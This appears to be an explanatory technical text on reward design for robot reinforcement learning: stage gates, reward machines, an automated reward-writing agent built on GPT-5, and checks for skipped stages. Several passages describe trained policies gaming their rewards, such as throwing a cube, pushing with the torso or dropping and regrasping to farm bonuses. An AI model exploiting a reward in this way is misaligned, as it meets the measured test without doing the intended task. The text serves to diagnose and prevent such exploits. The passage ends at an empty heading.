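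A robot that achieves the goal by the wrong method may damage something on the way. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a library of skills for picking, placing, pulling and pushing, each trained with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Any collision with an object that isn't part of the skill also makes the reward 0, so the reward is the product of an outcome test and a method test. This is much less restrictive than a fixed sequence of stages, because it forbids only these collisions and lets the robot take any other route.

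Methods that work in simulation can also fail on hardware. At the minimum speed, the thrown cube moves sideways at about 1 metre per second. Popov and colleagues' simulated arm received a new command every 50 milliseconds. If a real gripper opened 50 milliseconds late, it would release the cube about 5 cm too far along, which exceeds StackCube's sideways tolerance of 3.3 cm. A robot that carries and lowers the cube can correct the cube's position until it lets go.

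An agent that skips a stage sometimes fails later. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that uses a small neural network to check the grasp before the reward moves on to the next stage. When the researchers removed this check and let the stage change on distance alone, the reward moved on before the robot had a secure grip, which they call "stage leakage". The agent often travelled to the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way. This happened on both tasks they tested, pick-and-place and pushing a coffee cup.

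A user may also specify the method, as in "push the package with both hands". A reward for getting the package to the goal doesn't teach that method.

Demonstrations can teach an agent some of the method even when the reward doesn't specify an order of stages. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) reports that simulated hands trained by reinforcement learning alone held a hammer unnaturally and used the wrist oddly to unlatch a door. Adding human demonstrations substantially reduced these problems. However, the demonstrations have to be collected, and nothing in the reward then stops the agent from drifting away from them.

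### Reasons to leave it open

A fixed order of stages rules out good solutions along with bad ones. For example, a gate that requires a grasp would forbid pushing on the first level of the Real Robot Challenge, where pushing is the easier solution. For a similar reason, Meta-World's second set of rewards was designed to avoid prescribing movements. Mu and colleagues instead excluded the cabinets that a robot could kick open.

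Many tasks have no single correct order. Half of the 18 long tasks on which Chen and colleagues tested their policies, including setting a table and putting shoes in a box, allow some freedom in the order of steps. Their method teaches the reward model about order by cutting a successful recording into segments, swapping two of them and labelling everything from the swap onwards as zero progress. For the drawer, the swap puts closing before placing, which is a mistake, but for a table setting it might only put the fork before the plate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the zero labels can penalise valid orders, and also recoveries from an error. A reward machine can accept several orders, as the next section explains.

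Enforcing the order also makes exploration harder. If an untrained arm meets each of three conditions independently on 10% of its steps, a sum of the three gives some reward on 27% of steps, while a product gives some on only 0.1%. Smooth tests help, and so does a gate that doesn't close fully. If the place term in the gated sum keeps a fifth of its value without a grasp, the pushed cube earns 1.58 instead of 1.00. Carrying still earns far more, at 5.90, and the agent gets some guidance towards the target before it can grasp. A strict gate would also discourage an agent from overlapping stages, which the box-carrying robots learned to do.

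Some designers fix the order of the stages but specify little about what happens within each one. *Real-IKEA* (2026) uses a four-stage reward for opening a drawer: approach the handle, move in closer, close the gripper, and pull. Only one stage's reward is active at a time, and the policy observes which stage it is in. Stage one rewards keeping the gripper open, but the designers left that reward out of stage two so that the policy could find its own way to start closing the gripper.

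Each gate also adds a test that the agent can exploit, so a designer who adds indicators to prevent skipping has more of them to get right. The brick-flipping agent, for example, triggered the grasp indicator rather than bypassing it.

### The Reward Design Agent

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) try to correct policies that reach the goal but depart from the instruction. Their system uses GPT-5, which reads both text and images, to write reward code and then judge the resulting behaviour.

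The system first breaks the written instruction into subtasks, typically about five for a simple task and ten for a long one, and writes several candidate reward functions, each a weighted sum with one term per subtask. It trains a policy on each candidate in simulation and records three attempts by each policy. GPT-5 then looks at images from each attempt together with the logged reward terms, and gives every subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 with a written reason. It is instructed that if a subtask fails, all later ones count as failed unless there is clear evidence otherwise. The system keeps the candidate with the best average score. GPT-5 may then reword one subtask, and it writes new candidates based on the one kept. The cycle runs five times.

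One of the test tasks asks a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. The researchers print an initial reward function that does little to enforce the contact requirement. Hand contact has a weight of 0.15, and two terms for pushing speed, with a combined weight of 0.15, count only when the hands are in position. The term for bringing the package closer to its goal and the success bonus of 8 count wherever the hands are. A robot that never uses its hands loses at most 0.30 per step and still collects the rest.

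In the run described in detail, the humanoid leaned on the package and pushed it with its torso. GPT-5 detected that the hands made only weak contact, changed the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands, and multiplied the forward-motion and progress terms by a two-hand contact score. In the code, this score is the smaller of the two hands' values, so contact with one hand isn't enough.

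In the published code, however, the new gate doesn't measure contact. It computes each hand's value mainly from its distance to the centre of the package's rear face. Two hands hovering 10 cm behind that centre score about 0.60, while two hands pressed on the face 20 cm to either side score about 0.36. An agent trained on this gate could earn more by holding its hands close together near the package than by pushing with them spread apart.

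Lee and colleagues tested the system on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and 4 whole-body tasks from HumanoidBench, a simulated humanoid benchmark. They compared it with the benchmarks' own staged or summed rewards, a success-only reward, and Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model revises reward code using only numerical training statistics. They measured success rate and alignment, which is how well videos of the policy matched the instruction according to GPT-4.1, an older model. Each task received 60 alignment ratings from three training runs.

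| Reward | ManiSkill alignment | ManiSkill success | HumanoidBench alignment | HumanoidBench success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Benchmark's shaped reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Success only | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

For the benchmark's shaped reward on HumanoidBench, the table gives the figures in the paper's text; a bar chart Lee and colleagues also published shows 0.16 and 0.05. Either way, the two automatic systems performed about equally on the tabletop tasks. On the humanoid tasks, Eureka succeeded somewhat more often, sometimes by throwing the package to the goal, while the Reward Design Agent followed the instructions better. With four tasks and three runs each, the difference in success could be chance, but it's what one would expect if following the instructed method makes a task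 harder.

On the package task alone, the policy reached the goal in every attempt by the second cycle, when its alignment was only 0.30. A designer who tracked only the success rate would have stopped there and kept the torso push. Further cycles raised alignment to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the benchmark's reward.

The alignment figures need some caution. HumanoidBench has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote them, and the benchmark's rewards weren't designed to satisfy them. The system also selects its rewards using one model's judgement of videos, and another model from the same company scores the result. The scale is unclear too, because the paper describes dividing ratings of 1 to 5 by 5, which can't give less than 0.2, yet it reports averages as low as 0.07.

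An experiment on two tasks, the package and plugging in a charger, supports the claim that most of the improvement comes from looking at the behaviour. Adding image analysis to a version of Eureka with slightly improved training raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Splitting the task into subtasks then raised success to 1.00 but hardly changed alignment (0.84). The method needs a lot of compute, taking 20 to 40 GPU-hours for a ManiSkill task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid one.

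The system still struggles when an early subtask's reward conflicts with a later one. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball consistently discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it. Lee and colleagues suggest letting the policy observe which subtask it is in.

### Finding skipped stages

The time spent in each stage helps to locate a stall and is also the quickest check for skipping. If a scripted carry takes 15 steps and the agent carries for only 5 steps in some successful episodes, it may be throwing the object, and those episodes are worth inspecting. The average can hide this, since 60 carries of 15 steps and 40 throws of 5 steps average 11 steps, so the designer should plot the whole distribution.

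A stage-to-stage transition table also shows the order in which stages occurred. It counts how often the task moved directly from each stage to every other. The hypothetical table below covers 100 episodes of StackCube, with the stage inferred from the size of the reward.

| From | To reach | To carry | To in place | To success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | – | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| Carry | 40 | – | 60 | 0 |
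| In place | 0 | 0 | – | 80 |

The success rate is 80%, but only 60 episodes brought the cube into place by carrying it, so at least 20 of the 80 successes came from throws or lucky drops. The cube left the fingers 40 times before it was in place, and 25 times it arrived on the green cube without being held on the step before. A grasp test that fails for a moment as the cube touches down can produce the same entries. The number of steps the cube spends out of the fingers distinguishes a throw from a failed test, since the test fails for only a step or two and a throw lasts longer.

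Neither check can find a false success, because both depend on the indicators that are wrong. When the agent flips the brick and the grasp test passes, the table records a normal move from reaching to grasping. To catch one, the designer needs a measurement that the reward doesn't use, such as finger contact for the brick, or a video.

Watching the episodes with the highest return is an efficient way to find exploits, because those the agent has learned usually score well. It can still miss some. In StackCube a throw has about the same return as a carry and may not appear near the top, so the fastest successes are worth watching too. Failed episodes with a high return are also worth checking. Chen and colleagues automate this last check for their learned reward by flagging any failed episode in which the estimated progress rose above 0.65. After three flagged episodes in a row on the same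 task, their program lowers the reward model's scores for all three. They warn that a failure at the end doesn't show where the episode went wrong, so the correction can also lower the reward for stages that the robot did properly.

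## Writing stage logic as a reward machine

The transition table for 100 episodes of StackCube records the moves an agent made between stages. A reward machine uses a similar table, but the designer writes it before training, listing the moves that count and the reward for each. A single current state then replaces the separate variables that hand-written rewards use for flags, gates and one-time bonuses.

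Before reward machines existed, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove argued in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) against assuming that rewards depend only on the current state, since people often want to reward behaviour that unfolds over time. A designer can add the missing history to the state by hand, but this is often difficult. *Rewarding Behaviors* instead attaches values to formulas in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the cube has been off the table at some point". Its algorithm converts a problem with these history-dependent (non-Markovian) rewards into an equivalent one with Markovian rewards.

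### The definition

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a reward machine four parts:

- U, a finite set of machine states
- u₀, the machine state at the start of an episode
- δ_u, a transition function that gives the next machine state
- δ_r, a reward for each transition

The machine doesn't read positions or forces directly. The designer lists a set P of events that matter, and a labelling function L gives the set of events that are true at each step. For manipulation, L is a collection of stage indicators like those described earlier. When the environment moves from s to s′, the machine moves and pays:

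$$u' = \delta_u\big(u,\ L(s')\big), \qquad r = \delta_r(u, u')(s, a, s')$$

As the second formula shows, δ_r returns a reward function, which may depend on distances and speeds. If δ_r instead returns a number for each transition, the machine is a simple reward machine.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a slightly different definition. It attaches the reward function to the machine state instead of the transition, adds terminal states that end the task, and lets the label depend on the action and the environment states before and after it. An event can then be a change, such as the cube leaving the fingers. In a simple machine of this kind, the reward is a number that depends on the machine state and the label.

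### The cube task as a machine

Four events are enough for the two-cube task. Event h is true when the fingers hold the red cube, and c is true when that cube is more than 2 cm above its starting height. Event t is true when the red cube rests on the green one, and f is true when the task passes ManiSkill's success test. The machine starts in u₀. When no row applies, it stays in its current state and gives a reward of 0.

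| Machine state | Label contains | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, reaching | h | u₁ | 1 |
| u₁, holding | h and c | u₂ | 1 |
| u₁, holding | not h | u₀ | 0 |
| u₂, carrying | h and t | u₃ | 1 |
| u₂, carrying | not h | u₀ | 0 |
| u₃, in place | f | u₄, finished | 5 |
| u₃, in place | h but not t | u₂ | 0 |
| u₃, in place | neither h nor t | u₀ | 0 |

The next table shows one attempt in which the cube slips out of the fingers. It omits steps where neither the label nor the machine state changes.

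| What happens | Label | Machine moves | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper approaches | none | stays in u₀ | 0 |
| The fingers close on the cube | h | u₀ to u₁ | 1 |
| The cube rises past 2 cm | h, c | u₁ to u₂ | 1 |
| The cube slips out in mid-air | c | u₂ to u₀ | 0 |
| The cube lands on the table | none | stays in u₀ | 0 |
| The fingers close on it again | h | u₀ to u₁ | 1 |
| The cube rises again | h, c | u₁ to u₂ | 1 |
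| The robot sets it on the green cube | h, c, t | u₂ to u₃ | 1 |
| The fingers open and the cube is still | c, t, f | u₃ to u₄ | 5 |

The rewards add up to 10. An attempt without the slip would earn only 8, a fault in the table's rewards that needs correcting.

The machine also prevents the robot from earning the success reward by throwing the cube. A thrown cube leaves the fingers before it lands, so the machine returns to u₀, where events t and f have no effect. The robot must then grasp the cube again to earn the reward.

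### Why the pair of states makes the reward Markovian

In DexPBT, raising the object past 15 cm gives a reward of 300 the first time and nothing afterwards. The arm and object can be in the same position both times, so the reward depends on more than the environment state. In *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, Hyde and Santos (2024) call this a reward conflict, where two steps have the same state, action and next state but different rewards.

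A machine state resolves the conflict because the two steps now start from different pairs, (s, not yet lifted) and (s, lifted). The pairs themselves form an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, the product of the environment and the machine. If p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads from s to s′, the chance of moving between pairs is

$$p'\big((s',u') \mid (s,u), a\big) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

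The next pair and the reward depend only on the current pair and the action, because u already holds everything relevant from earlier steps. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that any policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the original problem with its machine, so standard learning algorithms apply.

The policy has to observe the machine state u as well as the environment state s, for the same reason it has to observe a latched flag. A real robot therefore has to detect the events as it works to keep track of u.

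### Hand-written designs as machines

Stage flags that are recomputed at every step need only one machine state. StackCube's reward depends only on the current environment state, so a designer can attach the whole formula to a single machine state that always returns to itself. Any Markovian reward fits this form, and so does the semi-sparse reward, which equals the stage number. Under the 2020 definition, the semi-sparse reward can also be written as a simple reward machine, because the number the machine outputs may depend on the label. Under the 2018 definition, a simple machine with one state has only one transition, so it outputs the same number at every step.

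A reward machine represents a latched flag with two states and no edge from the second back to the first. For DexPBT's lifted flag, the first state gives the height reward, the edge to the second state gives the bonus, and the second state gives the approach reward. Several latched flags that turn on in a fixed order form a chain of states. If n flags can turn on in any order, the machine may need 2ⁿ states, one for each combination.

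Revocable credit adds an edge back to the previous state. For the latch described earlier, which switches off when the object is dropped, the drop test triggers the edge from "lifted" to "not lifted".

| Hand-written design | Machine | What a drop does |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed flags | One state that returns to itself | The reward falls because the label or environment state changed |
| Latched flags | A chain with no way back | Nothing changes in the machine |
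| Revocable credit | A chain with return edges | The machine goes back to an earlier state |

InterEvolve's stage programs for humanoid robots can follow either of the last two designs, since each program is a chain unless it includes a rule for returning to an earlier stage.

The reward machine for the cubes uses return edges throughout, although a recomputed flag could detect its first three stages. Its memory matters only in u₃, because the machine reaches that state only if the fingers are holding the cube when it arrives on the green one.

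### Return edges and reward cycles

The slip in the trace earned 2 extra because the robot collected the rewards for grasping and lifting twice. An agent could drop the cube on purpose to collect them repeatedly. Suppose each lift comes 5 steps after the grasp, the drop 5 steps after that, and the next grasp 10 steps later. At γ = 0.99, repeating this cycle forever gives a discounted return of about 10.7 from the first grasp. An agent that sets the cube in place 20 steps after the grasp and finishes 5 steps later gets about 6.7.

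The return edge created the problem, since a chain has no such loop. As with the grasp bonus, a penalty for moving backwards corrects it. If each return edge subtracts one for every stage lost, the drop from u₂ to u₀ gives a reward of −2, and the trace totals 8, the same as the attempt without a slip. The endless loop is then worth about 0.8.

Because a machine is a finite graph, the designer can check for this fault on paper. The cube machine has four loops that pass through more than one state. With the rewards in the table, one round of each loop earns a total of 1, 1, 2 and 3. Adding the penalties brings all four totals to 0 before discounting. The same check is harder on ordinary reward code because the loops run through positions and velocities, which can't all be listed.

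The exact version, with discounting, assigns each machine state a potential and rewards the change in potential. If the potential is the stage number, and 0 once the task is finished, the reward is 0.99 for grasping, 0.98 for lifting, and −2 for dropping the cube from u₂. The endless loop then has a total discounted reward of exactly 0. Remaining in u₂ gives a reward of −0.02 per step, so a designer who uses potentials must also put rewards on the transitions from a state to itself.

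Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, use a potential that needs no hand-chosen numbers. They count the edges d(u) on the shortest path from each machine state to the goal and set

$$\Psi(u) = \gamma^{\,d(u)}$$

Moving one edge closer to the goal then gives a reward of 0, and reaching the goal gives 1. Staying put is penalized slightly, and moving away is penalized more. In the cube machine at γ = 0.8, the penalty would be 0.31 for dropping the cube from u₂ and 0.13 per step for waiting there. At γ = 0.99, these penalties shrink to about 0.03 and 0.01, which noise in the value estimates could easily hide.

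In some tasks, the designer wants the agent to find a loop in the reward machine and repeat it as fast as possible. For example, Toro Icarte and colleagues train a simulated running robot with a reward machine that gives a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points and has no terminal state.

### Fixed order, any order and alternative routes

Suppose the robot has to press a red button and a blue button before it lifts a cube. Both buttons spring back, so the scene doesn't show which ones it has pressed, and the reward needs memory. The edges of the reward machine define which orders of these actions count.

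| Rule | Machine states | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Red, then blue | 4 | start → red pressed → both pressed → lifted |
| Both, in any order | 5 | the same, plus start → blue pressed → both pressed |
| Either one is enough | 3 | start → one pressed → lifted |

In the first machine, pressing blue too early does nothing, and the robot has to press it again after red. To make the mistake end the attempt, the designer can add an edge to a failure state. Toro Icarte and colleagues use both versions in a task about touching coloured balls. In some sequences the agent may touch other balls along the way, and in others touching a wrong ball is a failure. The lenient version is probably better for the drawer task, since a robot that closes an empty drawer can open it again.

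The any-order machine branches and rejoins, like the 2018 paper's machine for an office robot that has to collect coffee and mail in either order and take both to an office. A machine of this shape grows quickly as subtasks are added. It needs 1,024 states to track which of ten buttons the robot has pressed, though 11 would be enough to count the presses if each button could be pressed only once.

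Many manipulation tasks don't need this memory, because what the robot has done is visible in the scene. Baert and colleagues used video demonstrations of block tasks in robosuite. Stacking three blocks in a set order can be done only one way, so one demonstration was enough. Placing three blocks at separate spots can be done in six orders and took six demonstrations. The positions of the blocks show which ones are in place, so a reward machine with one state could define the reward. The extra states split the task into steps so that each step can be rewarded.

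A reward machine with too few routes through a task can make a good policy look bad. In *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) point out that an agent learns what is best according to the machine, which may be worse than the best way of doing the task. In their example, an agent in a grid world can build either an iron bridge, from wood and iron processed in a factory, or a rope bridge, from wood and grass processed in a toolshed. It can collect the two materials for either bridge in any order.

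They compare three kinds of machine. The narrowest follows a single sequence, such as wood, then grass, then toolshed. The next follows one partial-order plan, which fixes only the necessary orderings, so wood and grass can come in either order. Their maximally permissive machine contains every partial-order plan for the goal. To build it, a planning program takes a list of high-level actions, with their preconditions and effects, and searches for every plan that reaches the goal. The machine's states are the partial histories that at least one plan allows. For the bridge this gives nine states, because wood then iron and iron then wood count as separate histories.

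The machine gives a reward of −1 at every step until the goal, so a policy can't gain reward by looping, and the best policy is the one that reaches the goal fastest. Their main theorem is that, from every starting state, the best policy under the permissive machine is at least as good as the best under a single partial-order plan, which is at least as good as the best under a single sequence. This holds because any behaviour that reaches the goal under a narrower machine also reaches it under a wider one.

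The theorem concerns the best possible policy, not how fast an agent finds it. In the experiments, agents trained for 10 million steps on each of ten maps for each of three tasks. The permissive machine gave higher final rewards than single-plan machines on all three tasks, but its agents took longer to settle, particularly on the task with the most plans. On one map, where the agent could fetch either gold or a gem, the permissive agent fetched the gem in 60 steps. An agent restricted to the gem plan also took 60 steps, one restricted to the rope bridge took 63, and one restricted to the iron bridge never finished.

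In the gem result, the permissive machine did no better than the right single plan, so its advantage in the combined results comes from avoiding wrong plans. The researchers also chose maps where the best plan depends on the starting point, which favours the permissive machine. When the designer already knows the best order, as with stacking two cubes, a permissive machine offers little benefit and slows learning.

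The list of high-level actions also has to cover every route a good policy might use. If it leaves out collecting grass, the machine gives no credit for a rope bridge. Similarly, a list for a tabletop robot that includes grasping and carrying but not pushing would give no credit for pushing. In the worst case, the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of actions, and Varricchione and colleagues suggest using only a varied sample of them. They tested the method only in grid worlds, not on continuous control.

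Adding a route manually can be simpler. To allow throws in the cube machine, a designer adds a state for a cube that has left the fingers but is still in the air. From there, the machine moves to u₃ if the cube lands on the green one, back to u₂ if the fingers catch it, and to u₀ if it falls to the table. The designer also moves the penalty for a drop to the edge into u₀. The same state allows one hand to pass the cube to another without losing credit.

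### Finite memory

A machine with finitely many states can distinguish only the histories that regular expressions can describe, which are patterns built from sequences, choices and repetition. Regular expressions can describe "grasp, then lift, with any number of drops in between", but they can't compare two counts that can grow without limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues note, for example, that a reward machine can't count how often an event has been true. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) proposes a related machine that can count.

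A reward machine can count up to a known limit by using more states. For example, one remedy for flicker is to require a placement test to pass five steps in a row, which takes four extra states.

Real-valued memory is a bigger obstacle for manipulation. DexPBT records two closest distances, each of which can be any number. A designer could round both to whole centimetres over a 40 cm range, but combined with the lifted flag, this would give about 3,200 machine states. It is much simpler to give the agent the two numbers directly, as Petrenko and colleagues do.

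### Events that the program can't detect reliably

A reward machine depends on accurate labels, and its memory can make the effect of a wrong label last longer. Suppose a grasp test wrongly comes out true on 0.5% of steps, independently each time. If the stage flags are recomputed at every step, each error affects one step. In a chain without return edges, a single error puts the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the episode, and over 50 steps about 22% of attempts contain such an error. The cube machine has return edges, so it recovers from the same error at the next correct reading.

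Toro Icarte and colleagues assume perfect event detectors, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for many real problems. They write that if a detector sometimes fails, it is unclear what the reward machine's next state should be.

One answer is to keep a probability for every machine state instead of a single current one. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, maintain such a belief, using Bayes' rule to turn sensor readings into probabilities of events. If b(u) is the probability of being in state u, a standard update is

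$$b'(u') = \sum_{u} b(u)\,\Pr\big(\text{the events move the machine from } u \text{ to } u'\big)$$

Suppose the cube machine is certainly in u₀, and a grasp on this step has a prior probability of 20%. The sensor detects 95% of real grasps and gives a false alarm on 5% of steps without one. If it signals a grasp, the probability of a real one is 0.19/(0.19 + 0.04), or about 83%, so the belief becomes 83% for u₁ and 17% for u₀. Later readings can shift it either way.

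The designer may also have no labelling function, for instance when the robot has only camera images. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) keeps the designer's machine and trains a neural network to recognise the events. Hyde and Santos infer both the events and the machine from recorded rewards.

### Guidance inside a stage

A simple machine with rewards only on its forward edges is at least as sparse as a semi-sparse reward. In the general definition, each state or transition can have its own reward function, so the designer can add guidance. For example, the reach term can apply in u₀ and the place term in u₂.

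If these functions give reward at every step, stalling becomes a problem again, and the ordering condition and the size of the success reward matter as much as they did without a reward machine.

A potential over both states avoids this. Let k(u) be the stage number and r_u(s) a term between 0 and 1 for progress within the stage:

$$\Phi(s,u) = k(u) + r_u(s)$$

A reward of γΦ(s′, u′) − Φ(s, u) gives the robot credit for each approach and each advance to a new stage, and subtracts the same amount, apart from discounting, when the robot loses that progress. In u₂, with the place term 1 − tanh(5d), carrying the cube from 20 cm to 10 cm from its target raises the potential by 0.30. If the robot drops the cube there, the machine returns to u₀, and the potential falls from 2.54 to the value of the reach term, which is at most 1. As before, the potential must be 0 in every terminal state.

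## Training robots with reward machines

A learning algorithm normally gets a single number from the reward function after each step. With a reward machine, the training program can also look up what the same step would have earned at any other point in the task and calculate in advance how far each machine state is from the finish. Toro Icarte and colleagues use both kinds of information to speed up training.

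### Replaying one step in every machine state

The state of the reward machine affects the reward but not how the arm and the cubes move. A step would therefore have moved them the same way whatever state the machine was in, so the program can work out the reward for that step in every state. This is called counterfactual experience.

Suppose the machine is in u₂ because the robot is carrying the red cube, and the robot then sets that cube on the green one. The program has the environment state before and after the step, the action, and the label, which contains h (held), c (clear of the table) and t (in place). For each machine state, it looks up the next machine state and the reward. The last column of the table shows the same lookup for a later step, when the fingers have opened and the stack passes the success test (f). The return edges carry a penalty of one for each stage lost.

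| Machine state before the step | Cube set down, still held (h, c, t) | Fingers open, cube still (c, t, f) |
|---|---|---|
| u₀, reaching | to u₁, reward 1 | stays, reward 0 |
| u₁, holding | to u₂, reward 1 | to u₀, reward −1 |
| u₂, carrying | to u₃, reward 1 | to u₀, reward −2 |
| u₃, in place | stays, reward 0 | to u₄, reward 5 |

Each row becomes a separate training example. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, write out the update for an algorithm that keeps one value estimate Q_u(s, a) per machine state. For every u, the algorithm moves that estimate towards

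$$r_u + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{u'}(s', a')$$

where r_u and u′ are the reward and next state from the table. One real step gives four updates, and the simulator runs only once.

The replay can teach the agent about stages it hasn't reached. Suppose the robot throws the cube and it happens to land on the green one. The machine is in u₀, so the robot earns nothing. But the replayed step from u₃ earns the reward of 5, so the agent starts to learn the value of finishing before it has ever placed a cube properly.

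With this method, the agent chooses an action while the machine is in one state and learns from it about the other states too. This only works with off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions a different policy chose. Q-learning is off-policy but PPO isn't, so the many robots trained with PPO can't use replayed steps directly.

Many replayed steps also describe situations that never occur or last only one step. A robot holding the cube high in its fingers is never in u₀ for more than a step, so what it learns about that combination is of little use. The replay is more useful for the two spring-back buttons, where the agent learns from a single press of the blue button the value of that press at the start, after the red button, and after both.

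### A potential computed from the machine

The second method gets a potential for reward shaping from the machine's own graph. The program treats the machine as a small problem in which the agent can make any label happen at will, and finds the value of each state by value iteration. It starts with every value at 0 and repeatedly applies

$$v(u) \leftarrow \max_{L}\big[\delta_r(u, L) + \gamma\, v(\delta_u(u, L))\big]$$

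until nothing changes. For the cube machine with γ = 0.8 and a single reward of 5 for finishing, this takes four rounds.

| Round | u₀ | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.2 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 2.56 | 3.2 | 4 | 5 |

Using these values as the potential, with 0 for the finished state, does not change the best policy, as with any potential. Every forward move now gives a reward of 0, including the last one, where the potential of u₃ cancels the reward of 5. Waiting gives −0.51 per step in u₀ and −1 per step in u₃, and dropping the cube from u₂ gives −1.95.

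The penalty for waiting is larger near the end, but the shaping rewards add up to −2.56 for any agent that never finishes, whichever stage it stops in. The shaping therefore guides the agent mainly early in training, when value estimates are still near zero and a new stage has a higher estimated value than one where the agent has already been penalized for waiting. If the agent doesn't reach the finish before its estimates settle, this guidance fades.

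Value iteration also counts each edge as one step. A robot that moves a centimetre at a time may need fifteen steps to carry the cube and one to grasp it, but the potential treats each as one stage. The designer still has to add distance terms to guide the robot within a stage.

### Stacking and sorting blocks from camera images

The assumption holds exactly in *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*, where researchers at Google trained a simulated arm with a two-finger gripper and a camera above the table. The policy chooses a point in the image, and a scripted motion picks up or puts down a block there, so one action moves the reward machine along one edge.

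The researchers built the machine from demonstrations and hand-coded tests, such as whether a block is in the gripper or in its bin. Every combination of test results that appears in a demonstration becomes a machine state, and an edge joins two states that follow each other. The machine state depends only on the current scene, so this machine has no more memory than recomputed flags. Its potential, which Baert and colleagues later adopted, gives the best action in every state a value of exactly 0 and all mistakes negative values. The researchers argue that values near zero are easier for large neural networks to learn.

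The experiments compared four agents, all of which received a reward for success. One had nothing else, one also received the shaped reward, one also observed the machine state, and one had both additions. On stacking two identical red blocks, the agent with only the success reward learned very poorly, and the agent with shaping but no machine state often confused picking up with putting down. With both blocks on the table and γ = 0.7, picking one up should be worth 0 and putting one down −0.147. The agent with both additions estimated −0.021 and −0.152. The agent with shaping but no machine state estimated −0.073 and −0.090, a gap small enough that it sometimes chose the wrong action.

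The right choice depends on how many blocks are on the table, which the network evidently had trouble determining from the image. Shaping alone was enough when the researchers made one block larger than the other. It was also enough when they made the blocks change colour whenever the gripper held something, which is possible only in simulation.

On a longer task, placing three coloured blocks in their bins, the agent that used shaping and observed the machine state needed about 2,000 training updates to learn a good policy. The agent with shaping alone needed about 10,000 to learn an acceptable one, and the agent that only observed the machine state never learned one. The paper's abstract claims a sixfold reduction in updates, but these figures give about a fivefold one.

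The results show the value of telling a policy its stage when the image makes the stage hard to see. They don't measure the effect of counterfactual experience, because the four agents differ only in the shaping and the extra input. The tests that determined the stage were exact because they ran in the simulator. The researchers think a real robot could use cameras and simple force sensors instead, but they didn't try it.

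### Inferring the machine from demonstrations

Baert and colleagues removed the hand-coded tests. Their program has to find both the events and their order using only video of the task. Their five tasks all use a simulated arm and include building a three-block pyramid.

An image network trained on everyday photographs turns each video frame into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar scenes. A scene such as "green block in place" turns up more often in the video than the moments in between, so the program looks for dense clusters of frames and treats each one as a subgoal. The frame nearest the centre of a cluster becomes its prototype, and each prototype becomes a machine state. An event occurs when the current frame is close enough to a prototype, and the edges between states follow the order of events in the demonstrations. The pyramid took two demonstrations because the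 two bottom blocks can go down in either order.

A person can check the result by looking at the prototypes, which are ordinary images. But the method needs careful setup. A scripted expert supplied clean demonstrations, and the researchers tuned the clustering and the distance threshold separately for every task. The minimum cluster size, for example, ranged from 15 to 110 frames.

They then trained agents on the inferred machines and on machines that used exact block positions, with ten runs of each. The program recovered the correct structure on all five tasks, and the learning curves were similar on most of them. On stacking three blocks, agents with the exact machine earned more reward. On placing three blocks at separate spots, agents with the inferred machine placed them more accurately, but only because two runs with the exact machine failed to learn. When a task allowed several orders,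 each agent settled on one.

*ARM-FM* (2025) generates its machines with foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models, rather than from video. The researchers tested it on five Meta-World tasks, including fitting a nut onto a peg and pushing a box with a stick. They replaced the benchmark's staged rewards with a reward for success only, then compared agents that received only this reward with agents that also received the machine's reward. They report a high success rate with the machine after careful tuning. The comparison doesn't show how the machine would perform against the original staged rewards.

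### A machine for a five-fingered hand

In these studies, either a script closes the fingers or the gripper has only two. In *Task-Oriented Grasping Using Reinforcement Learning with a Contextual Reward Machine*, Li, Zaman and colleagues (2025) trained a five-fingered hand and tested it on a real robot. Their reward machine has an approach stage and a grasping stage, and it ends in success, failure or the object being out of reach.

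Each stage has its own reward, observations and actions. During the approach, the hand can move only in three directions, with the fingers locked so they don't hit the object. In the grasping stage, the hand moves in smaller steps and the policy also bends each finger. Moving into the grasping stage earns a bonus, and the two bad endings carry penalties. Li and colleagues abbreviate their method's name to CRM, the same abbreviation Toro Icarte and colleagues use for an unrelated method, counterfactual experience.

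The policy succeeded in 95% of 1,000 simulated grasping tasks and in 50 of 60 (83.3%) on the real robot. With so few real trials, the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 91%. These results don't isolate the reward machine's contribution, because the method combines stage-specific rewards, smaller action sets and simplified observations. The task ends with the grasp, so the hand never has to place or release the object.

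### When the program detects an event wrongly

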